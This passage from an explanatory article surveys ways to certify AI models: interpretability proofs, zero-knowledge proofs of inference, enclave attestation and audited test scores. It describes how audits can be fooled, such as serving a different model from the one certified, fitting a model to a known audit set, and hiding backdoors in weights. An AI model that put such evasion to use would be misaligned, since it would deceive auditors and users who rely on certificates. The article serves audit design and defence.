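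The surrogates also explain very little, because in these experiments they are copies of the original weights. The measurements mainly test whether Andric's interpreter does the same arithmetic as the standard software. As expected, a TinyLlama assembled entirely from surrogates predicts text as well as the original.

Andric acknowledges most of this and calls the certificates "replayable, hash-tied empirical summaries". A buyer gets a test report that is tied to exact weights and that anyone with the files can repeat. That is better than a PDF from the developer, but the developer still picks the prompts.

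### Why the approach might scale

The best reason for optimism is that an AI could write the explanations, since a checker like the one for rearrangements gives a valid bound whatever explanation it receives. Some of the search for explanations already runs automatically on small networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) starts with a whole image classifier and removes components one at a time, as long as a network verifier can prove that the remaining circuit stays close to the original over a range of inputs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring explanations by faithfulness and complexity, and an automatic search could use that score as its objective.

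Developers could also train for short proofs, as they already do for robustness. The crosscoder bound gets worse when several features act on the same neuron. Penalizing this during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in how accurately the crosscoder described the model.

A more radical idea is to stop trying to bound the worst case. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu (2022) proposed heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. For the neuron with 10,000 small errors, a heuristic argument would give a likely error of about 1 instead of a guaranteed maximum of 100. Gross and colleagues suggest heuristic arguments as a possible way around their main obstacle.

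There is some evidence that this approach can work. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that estimates a network's average loss from its weights, without running the network on any inputs, and needs much less computation than sampling for the same precision. However, the networks were untrained and had random weights. Independence between weights is most plausible in such networks, because training works by creating dependencies between them.

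### Why it might not

The explanations available for large models may be too unreliable to build on. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested the readable stand-ins that researchers use to interpret language models, covering five model families with up to two billion weights. When they replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym, only about 9 to 16 of the 20 most active features stayed the same in the worst-affected layer. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 2 to 11 did. In one example, features about cultivating a pathogen were replaced by features about workplace culture, although the request still meant the same thing.

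Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2 changed its next word for 21% of the synonym replacements, and a faithful description should change when the model does. But Ladner and Althoff also measured the gap between stand-in and model directly. In later layers of GPT-2, both the verifier's upper bound on the gap and the largest gap they could find by searching were higher, so loose proofs don't fully explain the growth. Retraining one stand-in cut the proven gap by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a change of wording, and no verifier could track the range of wordings through the entire model.

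Heuristic arguments would deal with the compounding of errors, but they would not be sound. An honest developer's estimate may well be close, but a dishonest developer could look for weights with connections that the estimator misses. Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors show that structure in a network's weights can be indistinguishable from randomness. An auditor could accept such an estimate as evidence, perhaps better evidence than a test on a few thousand samples, but it would not be a certificate in the 1996 sense.

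The case against using these proofs for anything like a frontier model is currently stronger than the case for it. The useful whole-model bounds are all for single-layer networks, and the bound for a story-writing model with 33 million weights was vacuous. Better explanations of how models work could change that, but the proofs also need a formula for the right answer to compare with the network's output, which exists for maximums, clock sums and rearrangements but not for the hospital's scans.

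## Certificates for models whose weights stay secret

Every certificate described so far requires the consumer to be able to read the model's weights. The hospital needs them to rebuild a network verifier's equations, or to run the program that computes Gross and colleagues' lower bound. Frontier developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, because anyone with a copy could run the model without paying.

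A developer can make checkable claims about a model while keeping its weights secret. It can publish a commitment to the weights and prove statements about the committed weights, which takes a lot of computation. Or it can run the model on a chip that signs a record of what it ran. This takes far less computation, but anyone relying on the record has to trust the chip.

### Commitments

A commitment binds a developer to a file without revealing it. The simplest kind uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string (32 bytes for SHA-256). Nobody knows how to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a developer who publishes the hash of its weights can't later pass off other weights as the originals. If a file's contents are easy to guess, such as "yes" or "no", anyone can hash each guess and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the file before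 hashing prevents this.

A Merkle tree lets the developer reveal one part of a file without revealing the rest. The developer cuts the file into blocks, hashes each one, and then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains, which is the commitment. To open the commitment at one block out of a billion, the developer sends the block and the 30 hashes that connect it to the top. The hashes take up less than a kilobyte.

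### Convincing someone without showing the evidence

Suppose a host has found a way to seat quarrelsome guests at three tables, and wants to convince a sceptic that a valid plan exists without revealing it. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a method in 1986:

1. The host shuffles the names of the tables at random and makes a separate commitment to each guest's table.
2. The sceptic names two guests who have quarrelled.
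3. The host opens those two commitments, and the sceptic checks that the tables are different.

If the host has no valid plan, at least one quarrelling pair must fail the check. With 100 quarrelling pairs, the sceptic has at least a 1% chance of catching the host in each round. They repeat the check with a fresh shuffle each time, and a cheating host has about a one in 500 million chance of getting through 2,000 rounds. The proof is zero-knowledge because the sceptic sees only pairs of different table names in random order, which anyone could have made up.

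The host can also replace the sceptic by hashing the commitments and using the hash to choose the pairs. Changing any commitment changes the hash unpredictably, so the host can't steer the choice. A cheating host can try again with new commitments, but the designers make each attempt so unlikely to succeed that retrying doesn't help. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later.

In principle, the same method can prove that some set of weights matches a commitment and gives output y on input x, because that claim can be translated into a seating problem. For a language model, the seating problem would be far too large to handle, so practical systems use polynomials instead.

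### Turning a network into polynomials

Running a network produces a long list of intermediate numbers, and the producer has to show that each one follows from the earlier ones. For a ReLU with input b and output f, one equation almost suffices:

> f × (f − b) = 0, where neither f nor f − b is negative

The equation makes f either 0 or b, and the side conditions select the right one. Exponentials and square roots have no such simple equation, so the system fixes a public table of their inputs and outputs, and the producer proves that every pair it used is in the table (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026).

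Most of the work in a network is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a sum of products. The sumcheck protocol verifies such a sum without adding it up. Suppose four inputs, 5, 4, 3 and 2, have the secret weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the producer claims that the weighted sum is 30. Number the four positions with two bits, s and t. Then these formulas give the weights and inputs:

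> W(s, t) = 1 + 2s + t
>
> X(s, t) = 5 − 2s − t

The formulas also have values at points such as s = 3, where there is no weight. The protocol uses those extra values to catch cheating.

| Round | Producer sends | Checker confirms | Checker picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 + 12s − 8s², which is W × X added up over t = 0 and t = 1 | the values at s = 0 and s = 1 add up to 30 | s = 3, where the formula gives −23 |
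| 2 | −7 − 8t − t², which is W × X at s = 3 | the values at t = 0 and t = 1 add up to −23 | t = 2, where the formula gives −27 |
| End | W(3, 2) = 9, with a proof that it fits the commitment | 9 × X(3, 2) = 9 × (−3) = −27 | |

A producer who claimed 31 would have to send a false formula in round 1. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, so a false one almost certainly gives a wrong value at a random s, and the producer must then defend another false sum in round 2. At the end it would need a false value for W(3, 2), but the commitment fixes the weights and so fixes that value too. For four terms this saves nothing, but a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. (A zero-knowledge version also adds random masks to the messages, so that values like W(3, 2) reveal nothing about the weights.)

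To cover a whole network, the producer reduces the claim about the output to a claim about the previous layer, and repeats this until it reaches the input, which the checker knows.

This arithmetic is done modulo a prime number, so large totals wrap around, which can make a false equation hold. Cai and colleagues used this kind of error to forge proofs for the Linux checker. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, uses a prime of about two billion because small numbers make proofs faster, but a single sum in a language model can reach a quarter of that. Solberg therefore proves limits on the numbers in every equation so that none can wrap.

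### What is proved

The finished proof establishes a statement of this form:

> y = F(W, x, r), where W is the set of weights in the published commitment

Here x is the prompt, r is the random seed for choosing words and F is a public program. The proof shows that the stated computation ran on the committed model, but not that the model is good. If a developer commits to a network with a hidden backdoor, every verdict from that network still comes with a valid proof.

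A claim about behaviour has to be part of the computation. For example, F could be the checker for range certificates. The developer would prove that it has weights matching the commitment and a certificate for those weights that the checker accepts. The hospital would then get its guarantee about brightness without seeing the network. But the exact checker by Desmartin and colleagues took up to 40 minutes for networks with 13,000 weights, and proving a computation takes much longer than running it.

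### From GPT-2 to 400 billion weights

The first systems for language models were very slow. zkLLM, from 2024, handles models with up to 13 billion weights. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) ran it on Llama-2-7B, and a proof took 388 seconds. zkGPT, from 2025, proves runs of the much smaller GPT-2. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) report that it took 147.7 seconds to prove a run on 64 tokens, using a machine with 192 processor cores. The run itself took 0.095 seconds, so proving it took about 1,600 times as long.

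Adding cores beyond 16 didn't help, because they spent their time waiting for memory. Sanjaya and colleagues instead cut the network into parts and prove these in parallel. Neighbouring parts share a commitment to the values that pass between them, so the producer can't change those values between one part and the next. This made proving up to 6.8 times faster.

Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, cuts the network into layers and makes two proofs of about 3.5 kilobytes for each layer. Many of the figures for GPT-2 are projections. Wang measured 6.3 seconds to prove the neuron part of a layer, but measured whole layers only for narrower networks. Wang estimates that the complete proof would take 14 minutes to make on a GPU and six minutes to check on an ordinary processor. Running GPT-2 is far faster than that check, so an auditor who had the weights would run the model again instead.

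Proofs for much larger models followed in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which hides the weights. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg's Sable and the startup Attestable both prove runs of models with about 30 billion weights. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, describes Attestable's August 2026 figures as alpha results, limited to 16,000 tokens.

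| System and date | Model | Hardware | Time to prove | Certificate | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024, timed in 2026) | Llama-2-7B | RTX 3090 | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| zkGPT (2025, timed in 2026) | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 192-core CPU | 147.7 s | not given | not given |
| NanoZK (2026) | neuron part of one GPT-2 layer | one CPU | 6.3 s after setup | 3.5 kB | 0.022 s |
| NanoZK (2026), projected | GPT-2, all 12 layers | one GPU to prove, one CPU to check | 14 min | 83 kB | 6 min |
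| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4 31B | H100 | 0.019 s per token | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | not given |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, one token after a 1,024-token prompt | H100 | 58.8 s | 18.8 MB | 21 s |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
| Spot checks by Anchuri and colleagues (2026) | Llama-2-7B | RTX 3090 | 0.006 s | 3.4 MB | 0.012 s |

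The times for FlashProve come from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method that shares the model's name. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times plain inference. Sable's is 41 to 50 times, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens at public GPU prices. Sable's overhead is far below 1,600 times, but few customers would pay 6.4 cents for every message.

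Network verifiers still struggle with transformers of 76,000 weights, while FlashProve handles one about five million times as large. This is possible because FlashProve follows only one run on one input, whereas network verifiers check claims about every input in a range.

The two November systems prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the most likely next one. It can also cover every token of a stored reply, but it then uses a looser standard and doesn't detect whether the provider has cut the reply short. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choice of words and the decision to stop. However, it isn't zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals some values computed from the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover all the weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, where the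 customer's worry is that a hosting company runs something cheaper.

Both systems also require the provider to serve a slightly different model. Ordinary inference rounds its results, and the rounding depends on the order of additions, which varies with the chip and the number of requests it processes at once. A proof requires one exact answer, so Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests, so the loss may be tolerable. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead tries to certify replies from unmodified commercial software. One version took 450 seconds with a model of 0.6 billion weights, and it has not yet been proved zero-knowledge.

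### Spot checks

Anchuri and colleagues' scheme is tens of thousands of times faster than zkLLM because it checks very little. The provider runs the model and commits to every intermediate value. The client then picks a random path from one output neuron back to the input, with one neuron per layer. For each neuron on the path, the provider opens its value, inputs and weights, and the client recomputes the value.

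This works well against a provider that secretly runs a different model, because that model's values don't fit the advertised model's weights, and the mismatch shows up on practically any path. In the tests, the method could distinguish Llama-2-7B from its chat version, whose weights differ by only about 5%. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to construct false values that would pass, but failed on all 3.5 million paths they examined.

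But a provider that wants one particular false answer could alter a single neuron. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through the altered one. Catching the change with 99% probability would take about 19,000 paths and up to 64 gigabytes of data, several times the size of the model. The scheme also reveals the weights on each path, so secret models would need an added zero-knowledge layer.

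*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) makes full cryptographic proofs for only a sample of layers, which made one run with a 70-billion-weight Llama model feasible. Wang also allows sampling in NanoZK, but warns that the auditor must choose the layers after the provider has committed to all the values. Otherwise the provider can cheat in the layers it knows the auditor will skip. If an auditor checks 8 of 32 layers chosen at random, a provider that tampers with one layer has a 75% chance of escaping detection once, but only a 6% chance of escaping it ten times in a row.

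These schemes suit a company that serves millions of replies and would lose a contract if caught cheating. They give little assurance about a single diagnosis, where the chance of detecting cheating is only 25%.

### Proofs of training

A proof of training is meant to show that the committed weights came from running a stated program on a committed dataset. The producer has to prove every training step, in which the program runs the model on some examples, calculates how to change each weight, and makes the changes. Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes 882 seconds to prove one step for an image network with 10 million weights. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years to prove.

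Fine-tuning is easier to certify, especially with the common method that leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small add-on. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, a system for this method, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would therefore take about one and a half to three days. Another system, VFT, takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on several GPUs and can combine the proofs of all the steps into one certificate.

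*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) avoids the problem by having the developer prove how well the finished model performs. An auditor first chooses a measure, normally the loss, which indicates how badly a model predicts the next token. The developer then commits to the finished weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this commitment, and the developer proves the committed model's loss on them. The computation needed for the proof therefore does not depend on the length of training.

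For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and texts of 512 tokens, the commitment took 138 to 206 seconds, the proof 41 to 59 seconds and the check less than half a second. The proofs were 17 to 20 MiB. For a 13-billion-weight model, proving took 131 seconds. To get these times, Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on artificial numbers, interpolated some of the times and added them up. The times don't come from complete proofs about real models.

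Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, but it certifies only a finished model's test result. A developer who had copied a competitor's weights would pass just as easily. The certificate doesn't show whether the test result predicts performance on new data.

A genuine training proof could settle some disputes about data by letting the developer prove that a particular book or patient record is not in the committed dataset. This would rule out only exact copies, because changing one character changes the hash. Liang and colleagues' method can provide weaker evidence that a text was in the training data, since an unusually low loss on the text suggests that the model has memorised it.

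The certificate could also show how much computing power a training run used. The proof fixes the number of weights and the number of tokens processed, and training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a regulator could confirm that the run stayed below a legal threshold. But a developer might start the certified run from weights already trained in a much longer run, so the certificate has to account for the starting weights too. A proof about one run also can't show that the developer didn't carry out another elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help to verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development, but they couldn't rule out undeclared runs either unless somebody also kept track of the chips.

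### Letting the chip sign

Some processors can run a program in a secure enclave, a sealed environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that not even the machine's owner can read or alter it. The chip can then vouch for what happens inside, which is called attestation:

1. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the firmware and software that it loads.
2. The software in the enclave creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside.
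3. The chip signs the hashes and the public key with a secret key of its own, which nobody can extract if the hardware works as intended.
4. The consumer checks the signature using the chip maker's public key, and compares the hashes with those of the published software.

Only the software that the chip has identified can read what the consumer encrypts with the enclave's public key. The signature doesn't show that this software is correct, so someone still has to read its source code.

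*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for audits in which the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. (The paper has no connection with the startup Attestable.) The developer doesn't want to reveal its weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions, since the developer could train on them. Both encrypt their files and send them to an enclave, which runs the test and releases only the overall result. The chip signs a statement that links this result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log.

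They tested Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro enclaves with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: exam questions (MMLU), summaries of news articles (XSum) and conversations that may provoke toxic replies (ToxicChat). They had to round the model's weights to 4 bits to fit them into memory.

| | Enclave | Same type of CPU, no enclave | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
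| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Exam questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Running the test in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary CPU and, by Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, about 48 times as much as on a GPU. They report an overhead of 21.7 times compared with a GPU, but that figure matches the CPU without the enclave. Nearly all of the extra cost comes from using a CPU. With newer GPUs, which support attestation themselves, they expect an overhead as small as five times, but in 2025 they still listed the lack of support for several GPUs at once as a limit for large models.

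AICert, which the Future of Life Institute built with the startup Mithril Security in 2024, applies attestation to training. A Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in most servers, records hashes of the software as the machine starts, then links the training program and data to the weights that come out. This produces a signed list of what went into the model. Someone with the training data can hash it and compare the hash with the list.

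The prototype works only for fine-tuning, with public data and on Microsoft's cloud, and no outside party had audited it when it was released. The announcement says that a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but later says that the project doesn't yet detect poisoned models or datasets. The later statement is the accurate one, because a signed list can show that the developer used a certain dataset, but someone still has to check the dataset for poisoned examples.

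Attestation requires trust in the chip maker, which controls the signing keys, and in the physical security of the machine. Researchers have published physical attacks that broke the protection of such chips. According to noze, the declared threat model for attestation on Nvidia's H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This is a particular weakness when the developer is the suspect, because it may have the machine in its own building and plenty of time to attack it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from several makers, so that each reader can rely on a maker they trust. But this puts the weights and questions in several kinds of enclave, and a flaw in any of them could leak both.

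| | Zero-knowledge proof | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of inference | about 70 to 95 times with FlashProve | 2.2 times on a CPU in the 2025 prototype |
| Largest model tested | 400.7 billion weights | 8 billion weights, rounded to 4 bits |
| Training | single steps of fine-tuning, up to 13 billion weights | a whole fine-tuning run |
| Trusted base | the checker, the program F and cryptographic assumptions | chip maker, firmware, the software in the enclave and physical security |
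| What a successful attacker can do | forge proofs, by finding a bug or breaking the cryptography | forge results, and possibly read the weights |

Proofs require less trust than attestation, but they still require some. Anthropic's collaborators proved FlashProve's protocol sound in Lean but only tested the C++ and GPU programs that carry it out. NanoZK relies on a problem that a large quantum computer could solve, so someone with one might be able to forge its proofs. For an ordinary buyer today, attestation looks like the better choice. A government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty has more reason to use proofs, since the rival would own the chips.

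### Is this the model that passed?

A certificate is of little use if the developer certifies one model and serves another. A company could, for example, show auditors an unbiased model and use a biased one for its customers. The remedy is to give the model a public name that the developer can't reassign, namely its commitment:

1. The developer publishes the commitment in a log that everyone can read, so that it can't give different values to different people.
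2. Every certificate, whether for robustness or for a test score, states that commitment.
3. Every reply comes with a proof or attestation that states it too.
4. The user's software checks the proof or signature and compares the two values.

In Schnabl and colleagues' version, the enclave loads a model only if its hash is in the audit record. For each reply, it signs a statement containing the hash, the user's prompt, the reply and the audit result. Because the statement includes the prompt, the provider can't reuse an old one for a new question. If the reply turns out to be harmful, the user can take the statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

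Even when the commitments match, the user may get a model that behaves differently from the one that passed. Many providers add hidden instructions to each prompt, and these can change a model's behaviour as much as new weights would, so the statement has to cover them. The provider also must not choose the random seed, or it could generate replies until it got one it liked. Solberg derives the seed from a number the client supplies.

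Rounding the weights also creates a different model. Schnabl and colleagues let a developer audit a rounded copy and serve the original, with an attestation that the copy was made from the original. They consider the audit a valid approximation. In their test, however, the original answered 58.9% of the exam questions correctly and the copy 51.4%, so a certificate for the copy is only indirect evidence about the original.

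Not every reply needs a full proof, either. Suppose a company hosts an open-weight model but secretly uses a cheaper one for 1% of its replies. If it signs each reply when sending it, a customer can later pick 500 at random and demand proofs for them. There is a 99.3% chance that at least one of the 500 came from the cheaper model, and at Sable's price of 6.4 cents per request, the proofs would cost $32.

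## Certificates of test results, and the need for fresh test data

A developer can now prove which answers a committed model gave, even if the model has hundreds of billions of weights. Counting the correct answers adds little work, so a test score is the easiest claim about behaviour to certify for a large model. But the proof covers only the questions in the test. Using the score to estimate how the model would do on other questions requires statistics, and whether the estimate is sound also depends on when the developer first saw the test.

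### What a score can prove

Suppose the hospital wants to know how often the X-ray network is right about its own patients. It picks n scans at random, has radiologists label them and counts the network's errors. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits the chance of a misleading result:

> chance that measured and true accuracy differ by δ or more ≤ 2 × e^(−2nδ²)

For a margin of one percentage point, δ is 0.01. To bring the chance down to one in a thousand, n must be at least ln(2,000) ÷ 0.0002, or about 38,000 scans. The size of the network doesn't appear in the formula, so 38,000 scans are enough for any model.

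Extra precision takes far more scans than extra confidence. Going from 38,000 scans to 107,000 cuts the chance of a misleading result to one in a billion, but narrowing the margin to a tenth of a point takes 3.8 million. Accuracy is also hard to measure precisely for small groups of patients. If 1% of scans show a certain disease, the 38,000 include about 380 of them, enough to measure the accuracy for that disease only to within ten points.

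The calculation is different for rare failures. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in fewer than one in a million conversations. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of n conversations in a row without a failure would be (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about three million. Three million trials without a failure therefore support the claim with 95% confidence. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million trials. A chatbot that meets this standard could still give dangerous instructions nearly a thousand times a day if it handles a billion conversations a day.

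These calculations assume that the samples are independent and the labels are correct. Ten scans of one patient give the hospital much less information than one scan each of ten patients. If the radiologists mislabel 3% of scans, the measured accuracy can be off by another three percentage points.

### Valid proofs of misleading scores

Luck and colleagues use the term cryptographic model certification for schemes in which a developer proves a test result without revealing the model. The developer commits to the model. The auditor has test data, called the audit set, and a pass-or-fail rule, called the predicate. The rule might be that at most 5% of the verdicts are wrong, or that approval rates for men and women differ by at most two percentage points. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the committed model passes on the audit set.

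The proof covers only the audit set, but the auditor wants to know how the model behaves on the population that the set came from. Luck and colleagues showed that a model can carry a valid proof of over 99% accuracy on an audit set that the developer knew beforehand, yet score under 30% on new data from the same source. In their fairness experiments, models treated men and women almost identically on the audit set and almost as differently as possible on other data.

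The cryptography worked correctly in all of these cases. An additional proof of training would not have helped, because the developer still chose the training data. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit set regularly failed to detect a problem. Some attacks required the developer to know only part of the audit set. Most of the experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than neural networks, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary, but in principle any model that can memorise its test has the same weakness.

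Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly exposed. Three leave the crucial data to the developer. The other three are exposed if the auditor uses a public dataset, an option their original papers suggest. Of the remaining schemes, two check the answers that real users receive, and one, from 2022, makes the developer commit to the model before seeing the test.

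In proof-carrying code, a packet filter's certificate proves the same thing to every recipient, because it covers every packet. A certificate that an AI developer issues once, for a test it knew in advance, shows only how the model does on questions whose answers the developer already had. A score on a public benchmark is still informative if the developer is honest, but the buyer has to trust that it is, and the certificate was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

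### Fix the model first, then draw the data

The repair that Luck and colleagues propose changes the order of events:

1. The developer commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws independent test data and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves that the committed model passes on those data.

In Liang and colleagues' proofs of a language model's loss, the developer also commits to the model before seeing the sample. This works because Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model chosen without seeing the sample. Very few samples are misleading about any such model, but every sample is very misleading about some models, such as one that has memorised it. A developer who saw the sample before committing could pick one of those models.

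The pass mark must allow a slightly higher error rate than the auditor's target. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%, draws 40,000 samples, and passes models with a measured error of up to 6%. A model whose true error is 5% or less then has at most a one in a thousand chance of failing, and a model whose true error is above 7% has at most a one in a thousand chance of passing. A model with a true error between those values could pass or fail. To keep the same chances of error with 10,000 samples, the auditor would have to set the pass mark at 7% and could rule out only true errors above 9%.

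A developer can also keep submitting models until one passes. If it submits 1,000 bad models, each to a fresh test with a one in a thousand chance of a wrong pass, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. The auditor therefore has to count every attempt, including those the developer abandons. To discourage abandoned attempts, the 2022 scheme requires both sides to deposit money, and a developer that sees the test and then can't or won't prove the promised accuracy loses its deposit.

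The main drawback is that each audit's test data can't be reused, because the developer has seen them by the end. Auditors can collect new data each time, audit continuously on users' queries, or hide the test from the developer. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a live trial of hidden tests, in which encrypted memory kept the prompts from the developer and the weights from the evaluators. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered a private set of prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, and another set on harmful content in Singapore, prepared with that country's AI safety institute. The secrecy depends on hardware, so it has the same weak points as attestation. Scores also reveal a little about the test, so a developer who receives one after each of many submissions can gradually fit its models to questions it has never seen.

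Grading can cost more than collecting data, especially if doctors have to do it. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how an auditor can leave most of the grading to a developer it doesn't trust. In the simplest version, the developer grades every answer and the auditor regrades a random sample. If the developer misgraded 1% of 38,000 answers, an auditor who regrades about 690 of them has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one error. To measure a score to within g, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g gradings instead of 1/g². But it still needs on the order of 1/g² fresh samples, and Couteau and colleagues proved that help from the developer can't reduce this, except when the score is close to 0 or 100%.

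Honest graders may also disagree, for example about whether a reply is harmful. If the developer's and the auditor's graders differ on 3% of replies, the method can't distinguish between scores less than six points apart.

Competition between developers can cut the auditor's work further. In *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025), a buyer chooses between two models with the help of two rival parties, such as the developers who sell them. Both parties report the models' answers and the correct answers for a random sample. If their reports differ, the buyer checks one disputed item and then believes whoever was right about it. One check is enough if one of the parties is honest. Canetti and colleagues expect this to work also when both are dishonest but have opposite goals, but it would fail if they colluded.

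All of these audits convince the auditor who drew the test data, but anyone else must trust that the auditor didn't leak it before the developer committed to a model. For computer-generated test data, Couteau and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by seeding a public data generator with a number that nobody could have known in advance, such as a lottery result. A developer could publish its commitment on Monday, seed the generator with Wednesday's draw, and provide a proof of the model's score on the resulting test. Anyone could later confirm that the test came after the model. However, the score would measure performance on generated scans, and the hospital needs to know how the model performs on real ones.

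### Certificates that users check on their own data

A buyer may also want to know whether a model is as good as it could be. An error rate of 15% might be the best that anyone can achieve with the available measurements, or it might be poor work. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked how a developer could settle this for a client who has much less data. (Shafi Goldwasser also worked on the undetectable backdoors.)

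A medical test might call people sick if a blood marker exceeds some cutoff. The developer points out that 5% of people are sick with a marker below 40, and another 5% are healthy with a marker above 60. Any cutoff of 40 or more misses everyone in the first group, and any lower cutoff wrongly flags everyone in the second. No cutoff can therefore have an error rate below 5%, and the client can check both percentages on a small sample.

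For a rule made of d such cutoffs, the client needs roughly √d samples to confirm that the developer's rule makes at most about twice as many errors as the best such rule, while finding a good rule from scratch takes roughly d. But Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class of models for which verifying takes about as many samples as learning.

Many proofs of this kind require the developer to exchange messages with each new client who wants to check. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) turns them into a file that the developer publishes once. The method covers algorithms that learn through statistical queries. Each query asks what share of a population has some property, and any answer within a tolerance τ of the truth is acceptable. Many learning methods fit this format, including gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks,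 which repeatedly calculates how to change the weights to reduce the average error.

Each query can depend on earlier answers, and this is why learning takes so much data. After many rounds on the same data, the queries can home in on quirks of those data, just as a developer can fit a model to a known audit set. Answering k such queries reliably takes on the order of √k/τ² samples. If all k queries are fixed in advance, the order of log(k)/τ² is enough. Once training is over, the queries are fixed, and Ngo and Kim take advantage of this:

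1. The producer runs the algorithm on its own data and publishes the resulting model, called the hypothesis, with the answers to all the queries.
2. The user reruns the algorithm with the published answers in place of data. This regenerates the queries and must lead to the published model.
3. The user estimates the answer to every query from a sample of its own, and rejects the certificate if any published answer is too far off.

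For a million queries, √k is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of k is about 14. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with 107,000 samples, each estimate has at most a one in a billion chance of being off by a percentage point or more, so the chance that any of the million is off by that much is at most one in a thousand. Checking one fixed claim with the same guarantee takes 38,000 samples, so checking a million takes less than three times as many. Each answer takes a few bits, so the whole certificate would be smaller than a megabyte.

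If the user accepts, with high probability the model is as good for the user's own population as the algorithm guarantees. Ngo and Kim call this universal soundness because it holds even if the producer cheated or used data from a completely different population. The producer can publish the certificate once without the weakness that Luck and colleagues found, because each user supplies data that the producer has never seen.

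The method is a long way from working for large models. The user saves data but not computing time, because checking takes about as long as running the algorithm. The certificates would also be enormous. If every training step requires one numerical answer per weight, training a billion-weight model for 100,000 steps requires 100 trillion answers, or nearly 90 terabytes at seven bits each. The user also needs the model and the training algorithm, which many developers keep secret.

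Randomness is another obstacle, because the producer generates the algorithm's random numbers by hashing and can retry until it gets favorable numbers. With a million tries, the proven limit on its chance of cheating rises by a factor of about a million if the algorithm draws random numbers once, and by more than 10^17 if it draws them in three rounds. The method therefore suits algorithms that use fresh randomness only a few times, but neural network training usually picks random examples at every step.

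Faster checking may not be possible in general. Ngo and Kim show that for some classes of model, any protocol of this type requires the user to make exponentially many queries in √d, where d measures the complexity of the class. The guarantee is also limited by what mathematicians can prove about the algorithm. Nobody has proved that gradient descent produces accurate large networks, so an accepted certificate for such a network would show only that training on the user's population could have produced it.

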